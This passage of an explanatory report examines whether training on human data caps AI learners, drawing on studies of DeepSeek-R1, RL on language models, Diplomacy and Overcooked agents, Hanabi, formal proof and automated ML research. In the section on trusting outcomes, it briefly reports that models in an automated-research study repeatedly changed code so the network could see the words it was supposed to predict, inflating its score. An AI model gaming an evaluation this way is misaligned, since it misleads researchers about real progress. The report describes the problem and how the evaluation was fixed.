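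Demonstrations can come from people or from a stronger model. A stronger model may have found some of its methods through RL, so a learner limited by copying it is not necessarily limited by human knowledge. Models wrote the demonstrations in most of the experiments below.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero and DeepSeek-R1

The Chinese company DeepSeek ran one of the best-known tests of skipping the cold start. Its technical report, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), describes DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model that went directly from pre-training to RL on problems in mathematics, programming and logic. The reward depended on the correctness of the final answer and on use of the required format. DeepSeek skipped imitation because it suspected that "human-defined reasoning patterns may limit model exploration".

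R1-Zero's average score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Its answers became longer, and it increasingly checked its work and tried alternatives, although it had seen no task demonstrations of how to do so. However, it started with a success rate high enough to learn from. If it had solved every training problem 15.6% of the time, about 93% of its groups of 16 answers would have contained at least one correct answer. Real problems vary in difficulty, so this is only a rough estimate, but R1-Zero began with far more successes to learn from than the random agent in Montezuma's Revenge.

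DeepSeek used a KL penalty, but it was unlikely to keep the model close to its starting point because the coefficient was only 0.001 and DeepSeek replaced the reference policy every 400 steps. Even if DeepSeek had kept the first reference policy throughout, by the formula above the penalty would have stopped correct answers from becoming the majority only if that policy gave them a combined probability below roughly 10^−434. The model was more likely to be limited by failing to sample an approach. The run produced about 5.3 million answers, so an approach that the model used once in a million answers would have appeared about five times.

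DeepSeek brought back some imitation because R1-Zero was hard to use. It mixed English and Chinese within answers, its reasoning was difficult to read, and its training did little for writing or general questions. The next model, DeepSeek-R1, first trained on thousands of examples of more conversational reasoning. According to the first version of DeepSeek's report, models wrote most of these examples, which included readable outputs from R1-Zero, and human annotators refined them. The examples therefore reflected people's preferences about presentation, but much of the reasoning came from models.

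R1 then went through RL, a larger imitation stage and more RL. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives scores for the intermediate versions. The fourth column below shows R1 after the cold start and its first round of RL, the closest match to R1-Zero. Scores are percentages except for the Codeforces rating.

| Test | RL only (R1-Zero) | Cold start only | Cold start, then RL | Final R1 |
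|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (maths) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024 (maths) | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 78.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 65.9 |
| Codeforces rating (programming) | 1,444 | 1,534 | 1,687 | 2,029 |
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 83.3 |

The effect of imitation varied by skill. After RL, the version with a cold start was weaker than R1-Zero in maths and science but considerably better at programming and following instructions. The final R1 scored higher than R1-Zero on the AIME but still scored lower on CNMO, a Chinese mathematics competition, and GPQA, a graduate-level science test.

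The maths and science results could be a sign of a cap, but R1-Zero and R1 also differed in other parts of their training. DeepSeek let R1-Zero write answers of up to 65,536 tokens after step 8,200, and its performance jumped at that point. R1's first RL stage kept the limit at 32,768. R1 was also rewarded for staying in one language, which Guo and colleagues found slightly reduced its performance. Either difference could have lowered R1's scores, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of imitation.

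Guo and colleagues write more generally that human examples inherently cap models that have to replicate human thought. This is the familiar limit on pure imitation, but a model can improve a great deal after copying, as R1 did. Its AIME score rose by 15 points in the first round of RL, and the final model did better than R1-Zero on most of the tests in the table.

### Whether RL goes beyond the starting model

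RL may have improved R1-Zero by teaching it new methods, or by making it more reliable at using methods it already had. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried to distinguish these possibilities in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They measured pass@k, the proportion of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Models did better after RL when they had one attempt at each problem, but with many attempts, often hundreds, the same models before RL usually solved more.

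An example with two problems shows how both results can be true. Suppose the starting model solves the first problem in 30% of attempts and the second in 1%. After RL, it solves the first in 90% and the second in 0.01%. Its average success on a single attempt rises from 15.5% to about 45%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the starting model has a 92% chance of solving the second at least once, while the trained model has a chance of about 2.5%.

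Yue and colleagues concluded that RL mostly made existing solutions more frequent, while narrowing the range of problems the model could solve. Many of their models had no cold start, so in those models the limit came from pre-training or the RL method. They also found that training on demonstrations from a stronger model could extend the range of problems a model could solve.

Liu, Diao and colleagues at Nvidia (2025) argued in *ProRL* that RL can go further if it runs longer and covers more kinds of task. They started with a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had learned by imitating solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model. They then trained it with RL for more than 2,000 steps on maths, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following, periodically resetting the reference policy in the KL penalty. On some tasks, especially unfamiliar puzzles, the trained model succeeded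 where the starting model had failed in every attempt. Gains were smaller on tasks where the starting model was already strong, including much of the maths.

A starting model that fails every attempt in a test may still be able to solve the problem. With a success rate of one in 10,000, it would fail all of 256 attempts about 97% of the time. Some of the solutions in the ProRL results may therefore have been rare for the starting model rather than impossible. The distinction hardly matters in practice, because turning a one-in-10,000 success into a reliable skill is an important gain. The model can then build on that skill to solve problems it was even less likely to solve before.

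The two papers' results therefore conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Short RL runs on familiar maths can narrow a model's range, and longer runs on varied tasks can extend it. Neither paper tests for a cap as defined earlier, because both compare a trained model with its own starting point rather than with a learner that had no human start.

### When imitation lowers the result after RL

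*Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2025) quotes DeepSeek as saying that a cold start is necessary for later RL, and Meta as warning that too much imitation may constrain that RL. Kang and colleagues trained hundreds of models with up to 12 billion parameters on solutions written by stronger models, then applied RL on maths problems.

In one study, a model's score after imitation was an unreliable guide to its score after RL. For one group of models based on Llama 3, the score after imitation explained only 43% of the variation in the score after RL. Models trained on the same examples eight times imitated better than models trained on them twice, but did worse after RL. Training on short solutions raised the score quickly during imitation, but solutions of varied lengths usually led to better results after RL.

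The effect of imitation also depended on the model. For a Mistral model, more examples improved results both before and after RL. A Qwen3 model scored much higher after imitation, but repeated imitation left it worse after RL than a version that had skipped imitation. The Qwen3 result is a direct example of task demonstrations limiting a learner. It isn't evidence that a model would do better without human text, because the demonstrations did not come directly from people and both versions had the same pre-training.

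Kang and colleagues also looked for early signs that a model would do poorly in the compute-intensive RL stage. Rising error on held-out solutions indicated that the model had copied its examples too closely and would gain less from RL. Success with many attempts per problem predicted the results of RL better than success on the first attempt. Both findings fit the idea that RL needs a varied starting policy.

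Jin and colleagues tested a model on rules that changed after training. In their card game, jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. During imitation, accuracy under the new rules peaked early and then fell, even as accuracy under the old rules kept improving. RL recovered some of the lost ability, but usually didn't raise accuracy above the earlier peak. RL worked only when it started from an intermediate stage of imitation, when the model solved roughly 40% to 80% of the original problems.

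A similar pattern appeared with a more realistic set of tasks. A Qwen model imitated solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, then went through RL on maths problems. Its average score on other kinds of test peaked at 55.3 during imitation, fell to 51.1 by the end of it, and recovered to 54.6 with RL. RL therefore repaired most of the damage from too much imitation. Stopping imitation at the peak would have left less damage to repair, and a short period of imitation might have been better than either a long one or none.

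Li, Ji and colleagues (2026) measured this more directly in *SPEAR* by training a Qwen3 model on 7,500 maths problems, using varying shares for imitation and the rest for RL. The demonstrations came from DeepSeek-V3.2, a stronger model. The final result was best when about 30% of the problems were used for imitation, and it declined as the share rose further. Li and colleagues suggest that a little imitation teaches useful patterns and formatting, while too much reduces exploration.

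The 30% figure is unlikely to apply generally. Using more problems for imitation left fewer for RL, so part of the later decline may reflect a lack of RL data. The reward also depended partly on how closely the model's steps matched those of a stronger model. Even the run without a cold start therefore learned from demonstrations, and a correct solution with unusual steps could earn less than one that followed the stronger model.

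Tests of that reward on a Llama 3 model give separate evidence of how much guidance is useful. Li and colleagues changed the weight on matching the teacher's steps. Accuracy on the 500-problem maths test was 28.4% with no weight, 30.6% with a weight of 0.5 and 28.4% with a weight of 1. The pattern is plausible, but the best and worst settings differed by only 11 problems, so the evidence for an exact optimum is weak.

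### Search agents with and without imitation

Two studies of agents that search for information seem to disagree about whether imitation is necessary. One, *Dense Process Supervision for Search Agents via Fact Utility Estimation* (2026), introduced FactAgent, which searches an encyclopedia, records relevant facts and then answers a question. The researchers took 600 demonstrations from the original model's own successful, correctly formatted attempts, not from people or a stronger model.

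The other study, *InfoAgent* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), used 14,000 demonstrations from OpenAI's o3, a much stronger model than the one it trained. The agent has to combine obscure pieces of information from the web, and o3 needed about 20 searches or page visits on average to solve a training question. The table shows the percentage of questions each agent answered correctly.

| Agent and test | Before training | RL without imitation | RL after imitation |
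|---|---|---|---|
| FactAgent, average of seven tests | 34.9 | 51.2 | 49.5 |
| InfoAgent, BrowseComp | 1.0 | 3.0 | 10.0 |
| InfoAgent, BrowseComp-ZH | 10.4 | 15.8 | 18.7 |
| InfoAgent, Xbench-DeepSearch | 20.0 | 33.3 | 35.3 |

FactAgent already answered about a third of its questions before training, and RL worked without a cold start (initial training by imitation). A cold start did make training more stable. Without one, the agent sometimes collapsed into producing garbled commands, which never happened after a cold start. But the runs reached similar final levels, and the one with a cold start finished slightly lower.

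On BrowseComp, InfoAgent's hardest test, the original model almost never succeeded, and RL barely helped without imitation. The agent trained without imitation made about 10 searches or page visits per question, compared with 34 after a cold start, and often repeated queries. On the two tests where the original model had some success, RL alone produced most of the improvement. This agrees with the games in the previous section, where demonstrations mattered most when the learner couldn't find reward by itself.

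InfoAgent's experiment also favoured the imitation start. The team chose RL questions that the imitation-trained model solved in 25% to 75% of attempts. That difficulty suited this model, but many of the questions may have been too hard for one that had skipped imitation. Starting with easier questions might have narrowed the gap.

Zhang and colleagues, whose agents learned by trying alternatives to an expert's actions, also ran RL directly on pre-trained models. These runs were unstable and did worst on all three tasks, including shopping on a simulated website, where the models had succeeded less than 1% of the time before training. All runs had the same number of RL steps, so the experiment shows that a better start helps within that many steps, but not how well the slower learners might eventually have done.

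Agents can also move far from their demonstrations. *GUI Exploration Lab* (2025) trained a model to navigate a simulated app, using routes that a program had generated from the app's map. After imitation, the model scored 98.9% on familiar navigation tasks, but in an interactive test it found seven-step routes only 1.3% of the time, even with five attempts. After RL that rewarded it only for reaching the right screen, its score on familiar tasks fell to 67.3%, while its success on seven-step routes rose to 8.3%. The experiment did not include an RL run from scratch for comparison.

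### New mathematics from systems trained on human text

Mathematics is a strong test of whether human data confines a system to what people already know. A computer can check a formal proof line by line, so the reward need not depend on a mathematician's opinion of the approach. DeepMind's AlphaProof started from human proofs and then learned from this kind of reward. It solved three of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, including one that only five contestants solved.

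AlphaProof shows that a system can learn from a small collection of human demonstrations and then prove problems it has not seen. But people had already solved the Olympiad problems, and problem setters expect contestants to be able to solve them, so they are a limited test of whether a system can discover something people have missed.

The proofs of autumn 2026 are much stronger evidence. In *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes OpenAI's release of an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, with a version that the proof checker Lean can verify. The result implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly improving on the standard approximations is NP-hard, so no efficient method can do it unless P = NP. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the proof uses a completely new construction.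 OpenAI also proved L = BPL, which means randomness adds no power to computation with very little memory.

No one had these proofs, so no one could have demonstrated them to the system. Starting from human text therefore does not limit a system to known results, and the version of the case against human data that puts a ceiling at existing human knowledge is wrong. The new construction is especially important because it is evidence against the idea that such a system can only apply familiar methods more quickly or reliably.

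We can't tell from these results how a learner trained from scratch would have done. It might have found the same proofs sooner, found better ones or made no progress at all. We also can't tell from the published successes whether a model missed other proofs because its training made certain approaches too unlikely. The same uncertainty applies to AlphaGo Master in Go.

The proofs also don't show that task demonstrations are harmless. The Qwen3 model that did worse after repeated imitation had also learned from human text in pre-training. Broad pre-training may have given OpenAI's system thousands of useful ideas, but training on a narrow set of worked solutions could still have made it less likely to combine them in a new way.

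A fair test in mathematics would train one system with human text and proofs and another with only the formal rules of proof. The same checker could reward both. The second system would need theorems to attempt, beginning with ones easy enough for an untrained policy to prove. If people chose those theorems, they would still influence what the system learned to treat as worth proving, even without showing it how to prove anything.

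## Whether success depends on acting as people expect

A proof checker accepts a valid proof however strange it looks to mathematicians. In many other tasks the reward depends on how people respond, so a competent but strange policy can fail. A learner can safely ignore human habits in a two-player contest where one side's gain is the other's loss. But if a task allows several conventions and the learner needs people to cooperate, a learner trained from scratch may master a convention that nobody else uses. The clearest evidence comes from the board game Diplomacy. Experiments with a cooking game show that a learner can sometimes avoid the problem without human data, by training with many different artificial partners.

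### Contests and conventions

A self-taught Go player doesn't need to know what its opponent expects. In a two-player contest like Go, there is a best average result that a player can guarantee whatever the opponent does. In rock-paper-scissors that result is a draw, which a player can guarantee by choosing at random, with equal probability for each option. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, explain that if self-play converges in such a game, it always reaches a policy with this guarantee. Training falls short of this in practice, which is one reason AlphaStar's designers used human strategies to make it robust against human opponents.

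The guarantee no longer holds when players have to match each other. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020) uses a game in which two players each pull one of ten levers without communicating. They score 1.0 if they both pull the same one of nine levers, 0.9 if they both pull the tenth, and nothing if they pull different levers. Self-play settles on one of the nine better levers, but which one varies between runs. The paper's method avoids choices that depend on arbitrary labels, so it picks the 0.9 lever, the only one with a unique reward.

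Suppose each learner then joins a group of people who always pull lever 3. These are the expected rewards:

| How the learner trained | With its own copy | With a learner trained separately in the same way | With the people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 1.0 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Choosing the lever that stands out | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Self-play after seeing one person's choice | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The self-taught learner has a one in nine chance of matching the people. More training won't help, because the learner already earns the maximum reward with a copy of itself, but a single human example solves the problem.

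### Diplomacy from scratch

In Diplomacy, seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. They write their orders secretly and reveal them at the same time. One player's unit can support another player's attack, but only if the support order matches the attack, so two players who want to cooperate will fail if they pick different targets, even if both are sensible. In the "no-press" version, players can't talk, so they have to judge each other's intentions from earlier moves.

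In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained an agent called DORA from random weights by self-play, without human data. They first tested the method on a two-player version of Diplomacy with the same map and rules. DORA beat top human players, averaging 87% of the available score in 26 games, or 78% after a correction for luck. A program trained specifically to exploit DORA won about 90% of games against it, but the human experts did not find those weaknesses.

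The team then trained DORA on the seven-player game and ran games in which one agent played among six copies of another. If all seven played equally well, each would score 14.3%. SearchBot is an earlier agent that plans one turn ahead using networks trained on human games.

| Single agent | Score among six SearchBots | Score among six DORA agents |
|---|---|---|
| SearchBot | – | 1.1% |
| DORA | 11.0% | – |
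| DORA, second training run | not reported | 3.2% |
| RL from a human start | 36.3% | 3.2% |

A DORA agent did slightly worse than average when playing among human-like SearchBots, and a SearchBot did far worse among DORA agents. A general lack of skill can't explain both results. The clearest case is a second DORA, trained by the same method with only a different random seed, which scored just 3.2% among copies of the first. Bakhtin and colleagues infer that each run settled on its own set of mutually compatible strategies.

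The agent that started from human data did much better in games with SearchBots, but the data affected more than its starting weights. In training games, the agent could choose only from actions proposed by a network trained to imitate people, and the team never updated that network.

### Planning around human habits

*Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) introduced piKL, which applies a KL penalty while the agent plans its move. After enough planning steps, an action's probability follows the formula from the previous section, with the action's expected score as the reward and λ in place of β. The pull towards human behaviour still restrains the agent, but it also helps the agent predict what other players will do. In Diplomacy, piKL predicted human actions as accurately as pure imitation and played much better. In chess and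 Go, a moderate pull improved both playing strength and the prediction of human moves, perhaps because strong human players plan ahead and a pure imitator doesn't.

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, used the idea to train Diplodocus. When it plans, Diplodocus assumes players differ in how closely they follow human habits, and draws each player's λ from values between 0.0001 and 0.1. After the first turn, it chooses its own action with λ set to 0.0001.

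Suppose an attack would raise a player's expected score by 0.05, but people choose a quieter move 1,000 times as often. A player attacks 0.16% of the time with λ at 0.1, 13% of the time with λ at 0.01, and almost always with λ at 0.0001. Diplodocus can therefore predict that others will play like people and still choose moves that people rarely make.

The team compared agents that shared a network design by placing each in games with a varied population of other agents:

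| Agent | Use of human data | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | none | 13% |
| DNVI | starting weights | 15% |
| BRBot | trained to play well against a fixed imitator | 18% |
| DNVI-NPU | starting weights, plus a human-trained network that proposes actions | 20% |
| Diplodocus-High | penalty during training and play | 28% |
| Diplodocus-Low | the same, with a weaker pull for some players | 29% |

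Each score has a standard error of about one point, so starting from weights trained on human data may not have helped on its own. Without a penalty for departing from human play, the agent drifted away from it as training continued. AlphaStar also gained more from RL when its penalty stayed in place, but mainly because the penalty preserved useful strategies. In Diplomacy, the penalty also keeps the agent's predictions about other players realistic. Much of the test population had learned from human data, which favoured agents that predict human play, so the team also ran a tournament with people.

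The tournament had 200 games and 62 human participants, from beginners to experts. Four agents played 50 games each. Every game had one agent and six people, and nobody knew which player was the agent. The organisers paid people by the hour to discourage collusion.

Diplodocus-High averaged 27% and ranked first by Elo among the 43 participants, human or artificial, who played at least five games. Diplodocus-Low averaged 26% and came third, BRBot averaged 23% and came sixth, and DORA averaged 13% and came 32nd. With standard errors of 3 to 4 points, the gap between Diplodocus and DORA is unlikely to be chance, but the results don't show that Diplodocus is better than the best people. Three experts who reviewed the games without knowing which agent was which all named a Diplodocus agent as the one they would most like to cooperate with.

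DORA, an agent trained from scratch, scored close to the 14.3% average, so it could compete with people. But it lost the superhuman advantage that the same method had achieved in the two-player game.

In full Diplomacy, players also negotiate in writing, and self-play gives agents no incentive to negotiate in English. Meta's Cicero (2022) combined a language model trained on people's messages with planning based on piKL. In an online league, it ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game.

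### Artificial partners in Overcooked

In the game Overcooked, two cooks share a kitchen and earn the same reward for each soup they deliver. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019) used the game to argue that agents need human data to cooperate with people. Its self-taught agents worked very well together but much worse with a simulated human partner.

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) challenged that conclusion in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*. They trained 32 agents separately by self-play and saved each at the beginning, middle and end of training. A new agent then learned to cooperate with all 96 versions. Because these partners differed in habits and skill, the new agent had to adapt to whichever one it met. In tests with 114 people in five kitchens, the new agent delivered more soups than an agent trained with a model that imitated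 human players, and people preferred working with the new agent.

Removing the unskilled partners (the early and middle versions) from training cut deliveries with a simulated human from 10.6 to 4.7 per game. An agent trained only with experts may not have learned what to do when its partner stands still or makes a mistake.

However, the comparison put human data at a disadvantage, because Strouse and colleagues recorded five human games per kitchen and used only half of that data to train the clone. More data might have changed the result.

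Overcooked may also be a poor test of conventions. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) trained self-play agents from a wider range of starting situations. They collected these situations from games between agents from separate training runs, but never trained agents from different runs together. In one kitchen, the wider range of starts raised the average score with unfamiliar partners from 59 to 140, so much of the earlier failure came from agents meeting situations they had never seen.

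Training with varied partners helped much less in kitchens that Gessler and colleagues built, where one cook must tell the other a hidden recipe. Agents trained by Strouse's method averaged between 1 and 46 points with new partners, while ordinary self-play agents scored about 150 or more with copies of themselves. Strouse's method might have worked better with a larger set of training partners, and the tests did not include people.

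Recent work has improved cooperation with people by varying the kitchens as well. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025) found that an agent trained only with itself, but in many kitchens, could cooperate with people in unfamiliar ones. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) varied both kitchens and partners. In games with 73 people in two kitchens it had never trained on, the resulting agent scored higher than five earlier agents, most of which had trained on those kitchens. None of the six agents had used human data, so the study shows how well agents trained on artificial variety can cooperate with people, but not whether human data would improve them.

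Training with varied artificial partners can't teach an agent about a human preference that the reward leaves out. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of a person who dislikes onions and wants to make tomato soup, although onion soup takes fewer moves. All the artificial partners make onion soup, because that is the best way to earn the reward. An agent trained with them by Strouse's method spoils the person's tomato soup.

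### How much human data a convention requires

The card game Hanabi depends more heavily on conventions. Players see each other's cards but not their own, and give limited hints about which to play. The maximum score is 25. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025) tested agents with artificial partners trained to play like people from an online community.

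| Method | Human games used | Average two-player score |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | none | 10.16 |
| Strouse's method | none | 14.01 |
| Off-belief learning | none | 21.04 |
| RL with a human clone as partner | 1,858 | 19.41 |
| RL with a human clone as partner | 101,096 | 22.59 |

Off-belief learning trains an agent to rely on what a hint literally reveals instead of on a private code. It did better than an agent trained with a clone of the play in 1,858 human games, even though the test partners followed conventions it had never seen. The agent trained with the full collection of human games did best, but the test partners had learned from the same games, which probably helped. Human data therefore seems useful here, but a small collection helped less than a good training method that used none.

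Learning from people also can't supply a convention that people don't have. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) tested language models on a game in which one player sees a cat or a dog and the other must guess which. A correct guess earns 10 and a wrong one loses 10. The first player can signal for free with a light, or pay 5 to reveal the animal. Without an agreed code, signalling earns 0 on average and revealing earns 5. Gemini 3 Pro turned the light on to mean a cat, while GPT-5.2 took it to mean a dog, and each described its own choice as natural. Pairs of different models averaged well below 5, and newer models were not reliably better. When both players received the same short set of coordination principles, the models consistently revealed the animal.

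These results narrow the claim that human data is necessary. A learner can do without such data if varied training prepares it for whatever people do, or if it can find a choice that works without prior agreement. It needs some information about people when they follow an arbitrary convention or when the reward leaves out their preferences. The reward may leave them out in research, where an idea's value depends partly on whether others recognise it.

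### Data that identifies the task

An agent can need very little data to learn what its partners expect. Lerer and Peysakhovich trained ten simulated drivers to reach their goals on a grid. Some self-play runs settled on driving on the left and others on the right. Drivers from the same run did well together, but those from runs with different conventions did not. They then trained a new driver using RL with an added imitation term, based on a few observed actions from the group it would join. The new driver learned the group's convention and did almost as well as if it had trained with the group. Imitation without RL was not enough, because the few actions contained too little information to teach driving.

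In Montezuma's Revenge, a demonstration helped the learner reach a reward that the game already defined, and Go-Explore later reached that reward without a demonstration. In the traffic game, the simulator rewards driving on the left and on the right equally, so the learner cannot find out by exploring which side the group uses. Here, human data specifies the task as well as showing how to do it.

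## How learning research judgment compares with learning these games

The games so far all have fixed rules and a definite result, but research varies in how clearly its results can be judged. A computer can check every step of a formal proof, while a scientist who spends five years on one problem may never learn whether another would have been a better choice. It therefore helps to separate three kinds of research: formal proof, machine-learning experiments with a measured score, and the choice of open-ended problems, which has no agreed score.

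Formal proof has most of the features that let AlphaGo Zero learn without human games. Open-ended research has almost none of them, and its value depends on other people, as success in Diplomacy does. Machine-learning experiments fall in between because a computer can score them, but each score takes far more computation than a game of Go and may not measure what researchers care about.

| Condition | Go | StarCraft II | Diplomacy | Formal proof | Experiments with a score | Open-ended problems |
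|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal from an unskilled attempt | yes, in self-play | almost none | yes, in self-play | only on easy theorems | only if the code runs | very little |
| Cost of a trial | a minute or two | about ten minutes of play | low, in a simulator | low for each attempt | often several GPU-hours or more | months or years |
| Outcome | exact | exact | exact | exact | noisy, may not transfer | late and disputed |
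| Matched opponent | a copy of itself | a league of agents | copies, which may share private conventions | none, but problems can vary in difficulty | none, but ideas can compete on score | none |
| Simulated consequences | complete | complete in training | complete except for human behaviour | complete | only by running the experiment | mostly impossible |
| Value depends on other people | no | no | yes | not for validity, but for importance | not for the score, but for usefulness | yes |

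### What an unskilled attempt can teach

Random proof steps usually prove nothing, whereas even a random game of Go has a winner. Bansal, Szegedy and colleagues (2019) measured how much this difference matters in *Learning to Reason in Large Theories without Imitation*. Their system worked in HOL Light, a program for writing and checking formal proofs. At each step it chose from a small set of tactics, which are standard types of proof step, and selected earlier theorems to use with the tactic from about 10,000 candidates.

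The experiment comes close to a two-starts test. These are the percentages of 3,225 held-out theorems that each version proved:

| Training | No human proofs | Human proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | – | 49.95 |
| RL | 7.0 | 59.5 |
| RL with an exploration aid | 56.3 | 59.9 |

Ordinary RL without human proofs stalled because the prover had nothing new to learn from once it couldn't prove new theorems. To help the prover explore, the system suggested extra theorems that shared symbols with the statement to be proved. Many suggestions were irrelevant, but a proof step often works even with irrelevant theorems included. One common tactic still succeeded 97% of the time with four random extra theorems, but only 6% of the time with 32. The system then removed the theorems that a proof didn't need and trained on the rest.

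Formal proof therefore looked like StarCraft with one method of exploration and much more like Go with another. The version that started from human proofs still finished 3.6 points ahead when both versions had the exploration aid, so this experiment shows no sign that human data capped performance. People chose the theorems and their order even for the version that saw no human proofs.

A network with random weights would write programs that don't run, so it would have nothing to learn from in machine-learning research either. Models trained on human text can write programs that do run. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked language models for ideas to improve two training programs, had models write the code, and then ran it. When Claude 4.5 Sonnet implemented its own ideas, 84% produced a valid score on the first task and 90% on the second.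 The best of its 50 ideas for the first task raised accuracy on a maths test from 48.0% to 60.4%.

A poorly chosen open-ended problem can teach much less. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026) points out that a negative result may mean that the method is flawed, the evaluation is wrong, or the researcher has found something interesting. Telling which requires research judgment, so beginners learn the least from the result.

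### The cost of a trial

In its first run, AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in three days, or about 19 a second. Suppose that judging one research idea takes one GPU-hour. A thousand GPUs would then need 4,900 hours, or about 204 days, to judge 4.9 million ideas. At eight GPU-hours per idea, they would need about 1,630 days. The next table compares these hypothetical figures with two real projects.

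| Type of trial | GPU-hours per outcome | Time for 4.9 million outcomes on 1,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Illustrative short experiment | 1 | 204 days |
| Si and colleagues, training a small language model | 3.3 | 681 days |
| Illustrative longer experiment | 8 | 1,630 days |
| *MLE Agents* (2026), improving a recommendation system | about 290 | about 160 years |

The last row comes from a 31-day campaign in which an AI agent completed 1,252 runs and used about 360,000 GPU-hours, including failed attempts.

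Failed research attempts can use more compute than successful ones. *Camyla* (2026) describes 62 automated experiments on medical images, each of which tried proposals one after another, stopping if one beat the existing method. The successful experiments took 65 GPU-hours on average, and the unsuccessful ones took 130. A learner that starts with poor judgment would fail most of the time, so most of its experiments would need the larger amount of compute.

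The estimate applies to a learner that needs as many outcomes as AlphaGo Zero did, and one that starts from human data might need far fewer. Si and colleagues ran RL on only about 10,000 ideas for one task and 8,700 for the other. But AlphaGo Zero learned from more than the result of each game, because its search also supplied a target for every move. Experiments also produce logs and intermediate measurements, but a learner needs some skill to interpret them.

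Delay is a separate problem from cost, because more computers can't remove it. The second of those RL runs had 68 rounds, and each had to wait for 25-minute experiments, so the waiting alone took at least 28 hours. If each outcome took a year, 68 rounds would take 68 years, however many projects ran at once.

### How far the outcome can be trusted

Experimental scores vary by chance, whereas a proof checker gives the same verdict on a proof every time. The agent in *MLE Agents* used 155 of its 1,252 completed runs to measure that variation. If two ideas differ by half the standard deviation of a single run, each needs 32 runs before the expected difference between their averages is twice its standard error. RL can average over many ideas, so it doesn't have to settle every such comparison, but noise still increases the number of trials it needs.

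A score can also be precise but misleading. During development, Si and colleagues found several times that a model's changes let the network see the words it was supposed to predict. They blocked this by fixing the evaluation code. But an idea that really does help a small network in a short run may still do nothing for a large one, and they couldn't rule that out by fixing the code.

### Opponents and simulators

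A theorem, unlike an opponent in self-play, doesn't get harder as the learner improves. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues add in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (2025) that mathematics has no single starting position from which self-play could reach every problem, so they gave AlphaProof a very large supply of problems.

A language model translated about 1 million problems from ordinary mathematical writing into about 80 million formal statements. AlphaProof tried to either prove or disprove each one, chosen at random, so even a bad translation gave it a problem to work on. A component called the matchmaker selected which statements to attempt and how much computation to spend on them. For especially hard problems, another program generated variants, such as simpler or more general versions, for AlphaProof to train on.

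This partly serves the purpose of a matched opponent, but the supply of useful statements shrinks during training. By the end, AlphaProof had proved or disproved all but a fraction of the statements, and it learns little from a statement it can easily prove. The training also took a lot of compute, about 80,000 TPU-days. AlphaStar's twelve agents, which according to Vinyals and colleagues each used 32 TPUs for 44 days, took about 17,000 TPU-days on older chips.

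In machine-learning experiments, ideas can compete with each other. GRPO, the algorithm Si and colleagues used, rewards an idea for beating the average of its batch, so even a weak learner has some ideas that score better than others. But a safe idea can beat that average just because other ideas in the batch failed to run, whereas a Go player has to find strong moves to beat a strong opponent.

The three kinds of research differ even more clearly in how well they can be simulated. AlphaGo Zero could see where a move led before playing it, and AlphaProof can do the same with a proof step, because the checker immediately shows what remains to be proved. The only exact way to simulate a machine-learning idea is to run the experiment. *Learning to Ideate for Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026), which ran one idea on each of 128 GPUs, names this as a main bottleneck and suggests training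 a second model to predict how well an idea will work. But a predictor good enough to replace the experiments would already have much of the judgment that RL was meant to teach.

### When other researchers determine the value

A theorem's truth doesn't depend on other mathematicians, but its usefulness depends on whether they understand it and have a use for it. A new method or dataset becomes more valuable as more people adopt it. Because its value depends partly on other people, open-ended research is closer to Diplomacy than to Go. A learner trained only with copies of itself could develop tastes that no human researcher shares.

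The comparison with Diplomacy has limits because researchers change their minds when they see results. An unfashionable idea can therefore fail for years and then succeed, whereas a Diplomacy player who ignores the other players' habits does badly in that same game. A learner needs to know something about other researchers, but it would be a mistake to train it only to satisfy their current opinions.

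### Published papers as demonstrations

AlphaStar learned from recordings that showed what each player did at every point in a game. A scientific paper shows much less of how the research was done. Li and Chen (2026) argue in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* that the idea in a published paper is rarely the one the project started with, and that the steps in between usually go unrecorded.

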